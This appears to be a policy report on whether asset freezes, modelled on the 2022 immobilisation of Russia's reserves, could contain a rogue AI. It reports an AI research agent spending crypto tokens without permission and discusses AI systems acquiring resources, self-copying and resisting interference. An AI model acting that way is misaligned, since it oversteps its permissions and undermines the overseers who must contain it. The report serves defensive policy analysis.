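# Freezing a Rogue AI's Assets: What the 2022 Freeze of Russia's Reserves Shows

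## What an asset freeze is, and why one might be used against a rogue AI

An asset freeze is a legal order that forbids anyone subject to it from moving, paying out or otherwise dealing in a target's property, though the target still owns it. Governments use freezes against terrorists, drug traffickers, companies and sometimes whole states. In February 2022 a coalition of governments cut Russia's central bank off from about $300 billion of its foreign assets within four days of the invasion of Ukraine.

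No government has had to freeze a large fortune gathered by an AI system outside human control. Whether governments could do so depends partly on how freezes work, which officials and lawyers know from a century of practice. It also depends on what an AI could own and how anyone would prove it, which they know much less about.

### What a freeze does to a bank account

Suppose a trading company keeps $1 million in a New York bank, and the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the company to its main list of sanctions targets, a step called designation. The bank must then refuse every transfer and withdrawal, and it has ten business days to report the balance to OFAC. The company still owns the $1 million, but it cannot pay a supplier or move the money to another bank unless OFAC grants a licence. If a customer pays $50,000 into the account, the bank must freeze that too,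 because the rules cover future property as well as present. If OFAC later takes the company off the list, the company can use its money again.

The EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014) defines freezing funds as preventing any dealing that would change their "volume, amount, location, ownership, possession, character, destination" or otherwise make them usable. This includes portfolio management, so a frozen investor cannot swap one share for another. The regulation separately covers "economic resources", which are property such as houses, ships or machines that is not money but could be used to obtain it. The owner may not sell, hire out or mortgage them. On that wording, someone with a frozen house can go on living in it. A freeze on a computer would likewise stop its owner from renting it out or borrowing against it, but would not by itself switch the machine off, so a rogue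 AI that owned the computer it ran on could keep running.

The exact term for what happened to Russia's reserves is "immobilisation". Reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank holds to pay for imports and support its currency. *Seizing central bank assets* (Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues, 2024) describes immobilisation as an order that bars financial institutions from carrying out transactions with the assets but leaves the owner's property rights unchanged. The paper, by economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, uses "freeze" for both measures because their effects are so close.

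Confiscation takes ownership away permanently, so it needs stronger legal grounds than a freeze. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues collected 117 cases of sanctions on central bank assets between 1914 and 2024 and found freezes almost twice as common as seizures. Nearly all the seizures happened during a war or in the settlement after one. International law accepts a freeze as a countermeasure (a step against a state that has broken the law, meant to bring it back into line) partly because a government can reverse it, which is hard to say of a seizure. Going beyond a freeze is also hard in practice. At their December 2025 summit, EU leaders discussed using the immobilised Russian reserves to back a loan to Ukraine, but chose to raise €90 billion through EU debt and left the reserves frozen, as the think tank ECFR recounts in *Seven things to know about the EU's €90bn loan to Ukraine*.

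A freeze would probably achieve most of what is needed against a rogue AI, because the urgent aim would be to stop it from spending money. Deciding who finally gets the money could wait for years, as it has with Russia's reserves.

### Why the order goes to the custodian

Most modern wealth is an entry in somebody else's records. A bank balance records what the bank owes its customer, and a bond or share is usually a line in the books of a securities depository. To spend any of this wealth, the owner has to instruct the record-keeper to change the entries. Such a record-keeper is called a custodian, meaning a bank, depository, exchange or other company that holds an asset for someone else and can refuse to move it.

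A freeze does not need the owner's consent, so it can work on an owner whom no government can arrest or even find. The order binds the custodian holding the assets, which has offices, staff and a licence it could lose.

A freeze can depend heavily on one firm. Nearly nine-tenths of the Russian assets immobilised in the EU are frozen because Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, refuses to act on instructions from Moscow. Euronews (2025) put €185 billion of the €210 billion total at Euroclear and the other €25 billion in private banks. Euroclear was holding bonds for the Russian central bank when the war began, and as the bonds matured the cash stayed there, as The Irish Times' *How does the EU want to use Russia's frozen assets for Ukraine* (2025) explains. By September 2025 up to 90 percent of the immobilised Russian securities had turned into cash, according to *Confiscation of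 immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament.

For the same reason, a freeze fails when the owner holds the asset directly. Before the Second World War, Romania kept most of its gold at home, which Ferrari Minesso and colleagues note put it out of reach of foreign sanctions. A modern counterpart is cryptocurrency in self-custody. The owner controls it with their own secret key and no firm holds it for them, so a government has nobody to send a freeze order to.

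A custodian that is willing to enforce a freeze can also pay out because it does not know whose money it holds. Suppose that before its designation, the trading company had moved half its money into an account in the name of the director's cousin. The cousin is a nominee, a person or company that appears as owner while someone else has control. The bank compares the cousin's name with the sanctions list, finds no match and lets the payments through. OFAC's "50 Percent Rule" partly addresses this problem by blocking any entity that designated persons own by half or more, even if the entity is not on the list. But someone still has to discover the ownership. Attribution is the work of showing, to a stated standard of evidence, who or what controls an asset or carried out an act.

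### What counts as a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend. The first half of that definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

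Other bodies' definitions differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to AI systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fail to constrain the system adequately, which would include many milder cases.

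Both conditions in the February definition matter for a freeze because they exclude easier cases. If a criminal gang runs an AI that steals for it, the gang controls the AI and owns the money, and existing law already covers gangs. If an AI agent misbehaves but an engineer easily regains control by shutting it down, the developer can deal with whatever the agent had collected. The hard case is money controlled by a system that no one directs or can readily stop.

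Experts disagree about how likely that is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. The report found early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The rating is based on systems available up to mid-2025, which the reviewers consider a generation behind the frontier, so it is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

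### What money would buy

Uuk and colleagues set out the standard argument that an agent pursuing goals will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any objective. Money is the most flexible resource. An AI could use it to rent computing power and run more copies of itself, buy equipment, and pay people for work that requires a physical body or identity documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions identity checks at cloud computing companies as a step that models could not reliably get past. A paid human accomplice might get past them quite easily, allowing the AI to rent computing power.

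*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as a model for how a rogue AI might fund itself. The AI might copy those methods, spread itself across scattered data centres and put the proceeds into larger projects. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) quotes a description of agents' inability to hold and spend currency as a "huge limiting factor", and reports that companies are already working to remove that limit.

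No rogue AI is known to hold a large sum of money. The recorded incidents are tiny. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Fortune magazine, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that spent test tokens of little real value without permission. Cryptocurrency projects that advertise AI traders do hold large sums, but The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports that, on most of those platforms, researchers found no clear evidence that an AI was making the trades.

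### The case for a freeze, and the doubts

An asset freeze is mild compared with the other, blunter ways of containing a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes escalating from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and then to cutting off electrical power. That last step would probably affect billions of people by damaging medical, food and water supplies. A well-targeted freeze would hurt few bystanders, and officials could undo a mistake by lifting the order.

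A freeze also requires different information from a shutdown. To switch an AI off, someone has to find the machines it runs on, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible, for instance if copies have spread across home computers. To freeze its money, officials have to find its accounts, which may be easier or harder to trace than the copies but give officials a second place to look.

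The main doubt about a freeze is whether a rogue AI would depend enough on money. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), one of the few works to mention sanctions in this setting, argues that deterrence needs an adversary that weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI may not do so, and economic sanctions may lose their effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. The first objection matters little here, because a freeze stops the owner from using the money even if the owner can't be deterred. The second is more serious, because an AI that steals its computing power does not need to pay for it, so a freeze would hurt a rogue AI only to the extent that it buys what it needs.

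*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a simple economic model of an AI that places no value on human welfare and can either trade for what it wants or steal it. Humans cannot take away its ability to steal, but they can punish theft with fines, limits on electricity and computing, or the loss of a bond it has posted for good behaviour. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI would hurt humans less than the theft would. If so, trade is the AI's best option, and even a hostile system obeys the law. This result depends heavily on the assumption that humans keep the power to punish, which *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts. If the model is roughly right, sanctions that do little harm to the governments imposing them are more useful, because governments will really use them, and freezing an account is far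 less disruptive than shutting down a power grid.

None of this amounts to a literature on freezing an AI's assets. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* comes closest to treating finance as a chokepoint. It suggests strict identity checks at online financial services, cloud providers and work platforms to keep rogue AIs from accumulating resources. Gruetzemacher remarks that a rogue AI "may control monetary or physical assets", but the five kinds of infrastructure that containment is meant to target (data centres, networks, robots, factories and power) do not include banks or exchanges. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, which is a good reason to think about its money early. Any comparison with Russia therefore has to be inferred mostly from sanctions practice and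 AI research.

### Speed, reach, legal target and attribution

Whether the Russian precedent carries over comes down to four things.

A freeze is fast enough if custodians stop paying before the owner can move the money. In 2022, four days was fast enough to catch the bonds of Russia's central bank, but a program can send a transfer in seconds.

A freeze's reach is the share of the target's assets held by custodians who will obey the order. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues estimate that the $300 billion frozen in 2022 was about half of Russia's total reserves. For an AI, the share would depend on how much it kept in banks and on exchanges rather than in self-custody.

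A government can freeze a target's assets only if the law allows it to sanction that kind of target. Russia's central bank was an easy case because it is part of a state, and governments have sanctioned such bodies for more than a century. OFAC describes its targets as individuals, entities and governments, and a piece of software is not obviously any of these.

In 2022 nobody had to prove whose reserves were being frozen, because Russia's central bank held them in its own name. An AI could not easily open an account in its own name, so its money would more likely be held by nominees, by companies set up for the purpose, or in cryptocurrency wallets with no name attached. Investigators would have to show that the AI controlled the money.

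## How Russia's central bank reserves were frozen in February 2022 and kept frozen

Western governments agreed to freeze Russia's reserves on the third day of the invasion and had legal orders in force by the fifth. They could act quickly because they had spent three months planning sanctions together and already had most of the legal powers they needed. Keeping the reserves frozen has been slower and more contentious. The EU has added a new legal basis for the freeze despite opposition from two members, and Euroclear and the Russian central bank are in litigation over the money in Moscow and Brussels.

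### Three months of preparation

Planning began in November 2021, when Western intelligence agencies found strong evidence that Russian forces were building up along the Ukrainian border. US President Joe Biden asked his Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, to draw up possible responses to an invasion, according to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), which reconstructs the episode from officials' accounts. From then until the invasion, senior American officials spent an average of 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states, or roughly 130 to 200 hours over three months.

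Daleep Singh, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, and Wally Adeyemo, Yellen's deputy, led the American side. Both had worked in the Obama administration when it disagreed with Europe over how to respond to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The EU wanted to avoid repeating the embarrassment of its recent sanctions on Belarus, which were weak because member states had sought exemptions for their own industries. This time Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, kept the coordination in her office under her chief of staff, Björn Seibert. One EU diplomat described Seibert as the only person on the European side with an overview.

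Most of this planning was about which Russian banks to cut off from Swift, the Belgian messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. The central bank was not the officials' priority. The calls were still useful when the target changed, because by then the people involved knew one another and what each government could legally do.

The United States and the EU had the legal powers to freeze the reserves before they planned to do so. Executive Order 14024, which Biden signed in April 2021, allows the Treasury to sanction Russia for harmful foreign activities. OFAC could sanction the central bank by issuing a directive under that order, without a vote in Congress. The EU had restricted finance and trade with Russia since 2014 under Regulation 833/2014, and it could extend those restrictions to the central bank by amending the regulation.

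American officials also had two decades of practice. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the Treasury power to cut off any financial institution involved in money laundering from the American financial system. The Treasury used its new methods first against al-Qaeda's money and later against Iran, including its central bank. Stuart Levey, who led much of that work, argues that the Iran campaign set a precedent that officials can now follow very quickly. The United States had also sanctioned the central banks of North Korea and Venezuela, but those two countries and Iran were largely isolated from world commerce, whereas Russia was a major economy with $643 billion in reserves.

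### Thursday to Monday

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. A few hours later, Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent the US Treasury and State Department a written proposal to punish Russia's central bank. Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, raised the idea the same day at an emergency summit of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies.

EU leaders held their own emergency summit that night. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, told them by video that he might not see them again. Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister, pushed for freezing the reserves. According to an EU official who spoke to the Financial Times, he argued that Russia could use its reserves to soften the effect of all the other sanctions, so governments had to freeze them for the rest to work. The argument was probably more persuasive coming from Italy, which bought a lot of Russian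 gas and had often hesitated over sanctions. A State Department official also credited Germany's decision to scrap Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, with helping to persuade reluctant Europeans.

By Saturday 26 February a deal was close. Von der Leyen spent the day on the telephone trying to get the other governments to agree. Yellen was still going through the details of the central bank measure, and the Europeans were growing anxious that Moscow would hear about it. Von der Leyen asked Draghi, who had run the European Central Bank, to settle the details directly with Yellen, who had run the US Federal Reserve. They reached agreement by the evening.

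At about 5 p.m. in Washington (11 p.m. in Brussels), the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission jointly announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves in ways that would undermine their sanctions. According to the Financial Times, the diplomacy behind this decision took 72 hours.

The statement was a political promise that did not yet bind any bank, and officials had the rest of the weekend to turn it into law. The last-minute talks had caught the British off guard, and Treasury officials in London worked frantically to finish before markets opened at 7 a.m. on Monday. The EU acted overnight from Sunday to Monday. On Monday OFAC issued Directive 4, which bars US citizens and companies from any transaction involving the Russian central bank, the finance ministry or the National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund.

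Directive 4 left the central bank off OFAC's main sanctions list. On the same day, however, OFAC added the Russian Direct Investment Fund and its chief executive, Kirill Dmitriev, to that list. The Treasury described the fund as a slush fund for President Vladimir Putin. The listing fully froze the fund's American assets, while the central bank's were only immobilised.

Press accounts date the freeze to 26, 27 or 28 February. The legal texts, Directive 4 and the EU's Council Regulation 2022/334, are both dated 28 February. The joint promise dates from the 26th. The EU acted overnight, which explains the remaining confusion. *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022), a U.S. Department of the Treasury press release from that Monday, states that the EU had followed up "last night". Banks and depositories stopped carrying out the central bank's instructions once the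 rules applied, but governments took much longer to learn how much they had frozen.

### Why surprise mattered

With a few days' warning, Russia could have started selling its dollars and euros and buying assets that the coalition could not reach. An EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had already begun placing orders, so the rules had to be ready when markets opened on Monday. A sale of bonds or currency normally takes a day or two to complete, so a bank in Frankfurt or New York might not have completed any order Russia placed on Friday before the new rules prohibited it on Monday.

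The weekend timing helped a great deal because most markets and payment systems were shut. The joint announcement came about 33 hours before London opened, but Moscow could do little in that time. Cryptocurrency markets never close, so a rogue AI that held cryptocurrency would have all 33 hours to move its money if governments announced a freeze against it in the same way.

Russia had expected sanctions and had built up its reserves after 2014 as insurance against them, a policy observers called "Fortress Russia". Yet it still kept about half of the reserves where the coalition could freeze them. One likely reason is that no government had used this measure against a large economy before. Western officials had also given the central bank little attention, and their calls in January were mostly about Swift, so Russia may have had little warning even if it was spying on them.

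It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed. The EU official thought the coalition had surprised the Russians, who noticed too late. Adeyemo put more weight on how many governments took part. He said officials knew that Russia could not find another convertible currency (one it could freely exchange for others). Once the dollar, the euro, sterling, the yen and the Swiss franc were all closed to it, Russia had only poorer substitutes, such as gold and the Chinese yuan. Both officials had an interest in describing the operation as a success. But the Europeans' impatience on the Saturday suggests they did not want to rely on the coalition's size alone.

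### Renewals and a new legal basis

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia lapse unless all member states agree to extend them every six months. On 22 December 2025, EU governments extended them to 31 July 2026 (CGTN, 2025). If the freeze had continued to depend on these renewals alone, any one government could have released about €210 billion by refusing to agree. The assets were also poor backing for a long-term loan to Ukraine, because a lender could not be sure they would still be frozen the following year.

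Ten days before that renewal, the EU had given the freeze a second legal basis. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets or reserves, including those of any body acting on its behalf. The ban has no expiry date. It ends when Russia has stopped its war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after. Banks, depositories and other holders must report to the Commission every three months on any Russian central bank assets they hold, including cryptocurrency.

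The regulation is based on Article 122 of the EU's main treaty, which allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by a weighted majority, whereas sanctions are foreign policy and need unanimity. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, and Hungary's government called it unlawful, arguing that the EU was using an economic clause to get around a veto.

The Council of the European Union argues in the regulation's preamble that paying the money out would damage the EU's economy. It says Russia could spend the money on more sabotage, drone flights and other hostile acts inside the EU, and on the war, which would probably last longer and oblige the EU to give Ukraine more support. To show the harm already done, the Council notes that growth in the median member state averaged 1.9 percentage points a year below forecast in 2022 and 2023, and that governments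 committed more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to softening the effect of high energy prices.

The expectation that Russia would spend the money this way is reasonable. The claim of an emergency is weaker, because the reserves had been immobilised for almost four years and the ordinary sanctions were still in force when the Council acted. The preamble refers to a "recent stark deterioration of the security situation" but does not mention the six-monthly veto, which was probably the more pressing reason. If the economic argument is enough to justify using Article 122, the EU could use it against almost any hostile state that holds money in Europe.

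The Council also argues that the ban is a proportionate limit on the right to property because it is temporary and reversible. It is reversible, since the central bank keeps its legal claim to the money. Whether it is temporary depends on Russia agreeing to pay reparations, which may never happen.

### The lawsuits

The central bank can no longer get its money by instructing Euroclear, so it sued the depository in Moscow, and on 15 May 2026 a court there found in its favour. On 16 July the Russian courts rejected an appeal, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The court awarded the bank more than $250 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). That is more than twenty times Euroclear's core capital of about €9.2 billion, so the company could not pay without using the frozen cash, which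 EU law forbids it to hand over.

The Moscow judgment has no effect inside the EU for now, because Regulation 2025/2600 bars EU courts from recognising or enforcing any decision that Russia obtains in connection with the transfer ban. The regulation also puts the burden of proof on anyone who tries to enforce a claim. In July 2026 the rating agency Fitch judged that the legal and cash-flow risks to Euroclear from the frozen reserves were remote over the following 12 to 18 months. The greater danger is that a court outside the EU might enforce the judgment against any property Euroclear has in that country.

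Euroclear and the EU have both tried to reduce that danger. In June 2026 Euroclear was reported to be suing Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the Moscow ruling. In July the EU adopted its 21st package of Russia sanctions, which amended Regulation 833/2014 (Global Sanctions, *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package*, 2026). According to the European Commission, EU courts can now issue injunctions to deter people from enforcing unlawful Russian judgments in other countries. An EU company sued in this way outside the EU can recover its losses in a court at home, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package*.

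The central bank has also taken legal action inside the EU. In September 2026 it challenged a regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report from Russian state media. In November its lawyers told the commercial court in Brussels that "miraculous changes" to an EU regulation over the summer had dealt with legal problems they had raised earlier. The lawyers were probably referring to the July sanctions.

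The bank suspects that Euroclear helped shape those changes. It wants the court to send a bailiff and an IT expert to Euroclear's headquarters to secure any documents that would prove contact with EU institutions. It also wants a penalty of €500,000 for each day of delay, up to €10 million. The court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

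### The money at Euroclear, and plans to use it

The lawsuits have not reduced Euroclear's Russian holdings. At the end of June 2026, the company held €202 billion in assets belonging to the central bank and other sanctioned Russian owners. *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Mamaev, 2026), an article for Russian state television's news site, gives €204 billion for the end of September.

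These assets are less than half a percent of the €45 trillion that Euroclear holds for its clients, but more than 80 percent of its bank's balance sheet. The cash from matured bonds appears on that balance sheet, while bonds held for clients do not. Under Regulation 2025/2600, the central bank keeps its claim on Euroclear but does not own the cash that has built up there. This distinction helps the EU argue that it can take the interest on the cash without confiscating Russian property.

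Euroclear earned €821 million in interest on the Russian assets in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025, according to Interfax (2026). Mamaev reports another €3.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which brings the total to nearly €21 billion. Since 2024 the EU has taken a large part of these profits to support Ukraine. Euroclear set aside €3.3 billion of its 2025 earnings on the assets for this purpose, according to its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). By the autumn of 2026 it had handed over about €8 billion in total.

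Using the reserves themselves has proved much harder. EU leaders dropped a 2025 plan to back a loan with them after the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed it, according to Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. Belgium had the most to lose because Euroclear is a Belgian company and Russia would probably direct its legal claims and retaliation there. By September 2026 the debate had resumed, and a proposed EU custodian might win Belgium over, according to Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026). Less than a week later, the Commission said the assets were not its focus, as reported in Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026).

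In November von der Leyen proposed a further €45 billion loan to Ukraine for 2027, again funded by joint debt, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt* (2026). The loan would cover about two-thirds of a €70 billion gap in Ukraine's finances. Ukraine would repay it only after receiving compensation from Russia, as EconoTimes' *EU's Proposed €45 Billion Loan Would Tie Ukraine Repayment to Russian Reparations* (2026) explains. Slovakia, Czechia, Hungary and Bulgaria do not plan to join, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). Kommersant's *Фон дер Ляйен снова призвала к изъятию активов РФ* (2026) reported that von der Leyen also left open using the frozen Russian money to repay the EU's borrowing for Ukraine.

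### What the freeze cost the countries that imposed it

Euroclear has profited from the freeze so far. The company put its direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures at €146 million for the first half of 2026, plus €18 million in lost business. Over the same six months, it earned €2.3 billion in interest on the Russian assets. After these costs and the €1.5 billion it set aside for the EU, it had more than €600 million left before tax.

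European companies with property in Russia have done worse. The Council of the European Union describes seizures, forced sales, special taxes and limits on taking money out of the country. In September 2025 Putin signed a decree to speed up the sale of seized assets. It is hard to know how much of this to blame on the freeze, because Russia was retaliating against Western sanctions as a whole. The Council also cites much larger losses from slower growth and higher energy costs, but those come from the war and Russia's cuts to energy supplies.

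The freeze may also weaken the dollar's position over time. The Financial Times warned in 2022 that it could prompt a backlash against the dollar's dominance of world finance. A government that fears similar treatment has good reason to keep more of its reserves as gold at home, or in currencies that the United States and its allies do not control. If many governments did this, a future freeze would block a smaller share of a country's reserves.

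### What the freeze did to Russia

On the night of the joint announcement, a senior US official predicted that the measures would push the rouble "into freefall". The rouble fell sharply. On 28 February the Russian central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20 percent, and the government ordered exporters to exchange 80 percent of their foreign earnings for roubles. Within five weeks the rouble had regained much of what it had lost.

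These measures worked partly because the freeze locked up Russia's savings but left most of its income alone. OFAC issued Directive 4 together with a licence allowing certain energy-related transactions with the central bank, and in April 2022 European governments were still reluctant to ban Russian oil and gas. Exporters therefore kept earning dollars and euros, and they supported the rouble by selling them, much as the central bank would have done with its reserves.

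The freeze failed as coercion, meaning pressure to make a government change its decisions. Russia did not withdraw, and more than four years later the EU is still borrowing to support Ukraine. The freeze failed partly because the coalition had made no clear demand. Six weeks into the war, the Financial Times noted that Western governments had not defined what Russia would need to do to get the sanctions lifted. Regulation 2025/2600 does set conditions, but Russia would lose money by meeting them if the reparations they require came to more than the frozen sum. A government under sanctions can also blame foreigners for the hardship. Singh told Congress in 2019 that Putin had done so successfully after the annexation of Crimea.

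Defenders of the freeze can reply that its main purpose was to deny Russia the money, and that it has done this. On the first night, Draghi argued that the freeze would stop Russia from using its reserves to soften the other sanctions. One European official compared Russia to someone whose bank refuses to pay out their emergency savings when the emergency comes. In 2025, the Council of the European Union similarly argued that Russia's finances were so strained that it would spend any returned money directly on the war. The €210 billion frozen in the EU is large enough to matter, at more than four times what von der Leyen proposed to lend Ukraine for 2027.

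It is easier to show that the freeze denied Russia money than that it coerced Russia into changing its behavior, but denial is a more modest result. Russia could not spend the frozen reserves, but it is much less clear that it fought any less as a result, because it found other ways to pay for the war. The Council itself attributes Russia's robust growth after 2022 largely to military spending. A steady income would weaken a freeze on a rogue AI in the same way. If the AI kept earning through accounts nobody had found, it could replace its frozen savings, much as Russia's energy exports made up for the loss of its reserves.

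## How a freeze order reaches an account

A custodian carrying out a freeze order has to learn of the order, work out which customers it covers and stop their payments, usually without an official telling it where the money is. This worked against Russia's central bank because its custodians knew whose assets they held. It works less well when the owner uses an unfamiliar spelling, a subsidiary or another person's name.

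### The order and the list

A freeze starts with a legal act, which can bind banks at once or give them time to prepare. On 24 February 2022 OFAC issued two directives restricting Russian banks and companies, and both took effect on 26 March. Directive 4, which covers the central bank, took effect the day OFAC issued it, according to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal.

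In the EU, a freezing regulation binds banks in every member state without national legislation. It also overrides earlier contracts, as the Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) explains. A bank therefore cannot use a promise made before the freeze to justify paying a listed customer.

When the target is a listed person or company, the government also has to publish enough detail for banks to recognise it, because a name alone could match many innocent customers. For a person, the Council recommends giving the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, address and passport number. For a company, it recommends giving the place, date and number of registration.

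A rogue AI has no birth date or passport, so a list entry for one would have to rely on account numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and the names of nominees. Investigators would need to find those first, which would remove much of the list's usual advantage.

OFAC publishes its lists as data files that banks can load into their software, and it emails subscribers whenever a list changes. A bank that loads an update late risks a fine. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the office can fine a bank for a prohibited payment even if the bank had no reason to know about the prohibition. In January 2025 the maximum civil fine under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation.

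### Matching names

Screening software compares the list with a bank's customer records and with the names in payment instructions. An exact comparison would fail to match "Ltd." with "Limited", so most systems score how similar two names are. When the score passes a threshold the bank has set, the software raises an alert for an employee to review.

One common score, the Levenshtein distance, counts how many single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Changing "NPC International" to "NVC International" takes one replacement, though these could easily be different companies. Changing it to "N.P.C. Int'l", which is plainly the same company, takes about a dozen edits. A bank that sets its threshold loosely enough to catch the abbreviation will also stop payments to many innocent firms.

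Both variants come from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper that compared large language models with conventional screening methods. It tested each model on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses. On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best conventional method and detected 11 percent more true ones.

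They were also more than 10,000 times slower, a serious drawback for a bank that screens payments as they arrive. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using conventional methods for easy cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy. Newer models are probably more accurate than the ones they tested, but leaving out the names of individuals also made the test easier than real screening. The paper excluded these names because they often have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

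Bank of Scotland made that kind of mistake. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the British sanctions authority, describes a customer whom Britain had sanctioned in December 2020. On 6 February 2023 the customer used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands. The passport had one letter changed and one added in the forename, one letter changed in the surname, and no middle name. These variations are common when people write Russian names in English, but the sanctions software raised no alert.

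A separate check for politically prominent customers did raise an alert the next day, because the bank used a fuller commercial list for that check. Nobody began reviewing it until 20 February. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but thought both Britain and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account. OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

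The software failed at the start, and after the second check flagged the customer, staff took 17 days to correct the error. The delay did little damage because the customer was also slow to move the money. About £76,000 went into the account and only £1,383 came out, so nearly all the money was still there when the bank acted. An AI with access to the account could have emptied it within minutes of each deposit.

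### Blocking, reporting and exceptions

Once staff confirm a match, the bank has to decide whether to block the property, reject the transaction or let it proceed. If the customer is on OFAC's main list, the bank blocks the money by putting it in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States. If the payment is illegal but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects it, and the sender keeps the money and can try another route.

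The bank must report both blocked money and rejected payments within ten business days. By 30 September each year, it must also send OFAC a list of all the blocked property it holds. The money is already frozen when these reports arrive, so a slow report does not weaken the freeze.

Banks have good reason to freeze when in doubt. Under American and British rules, a bank that pays a sanctioned customer by mistake can face a fine. Under EU rules, a bank that freezes the wrong customer's money is not liable to that customer if it acted in good faith and without negligence. False matches therefore mostly hurt innocent customers, who may lose access to their money while the bank and the authorities check who they are.

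Officials have tried to make these mistakes less harmful. A bank that blocked property because of mistaken identity can release it without a licence if it reports the release to OFAC. The Council of the European Union recommends that people who match a list entry but deny being the target still be able to open a bank account. The bank should treat the money as frozen during the investigation, but national authorities can let the customer draw on it for basic needs. The Council gives the example of a refugee who needs an account to receive welfare payments.

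Licences also allow exceptions for genuine targets. A general licence permits a type of transaction for anyone who meets its conditions, without an application. A specific licence permits a particular transaction for a named applicant, and OFAC decides these case by case. In July 2026 OFAC (2026) listed four general licences in force under Directive 4. One allows transactions for Paks II, a nuclear power project in Hungary, even if they involve the Russian central bank. Another allows Americans to use clearing systems that the central bank operates, but does not let an American bank take money out of the central bank's accounts.

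Governments in the same coalition can disagree about what needs a licence. Russia charges foreign companies an "exit tax" when they sell their Russian businesses. OFAC believes that the central bank or the other bodies named in Directive 4 receive some of this money, so an American company needs a specific licence to pay it. The European Commission takes the opposite view in *Central Bank of Russia* (2023), a set of answers for businesses, and allows European companies to pay without permission.

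Under EU freezes, utilities can keep supplying electricity to a listed person's home without a licence, because the person uses it up and cannot resell it. Paying the bill with frozen money would still require a licence.

### Subsidiaries and front companies

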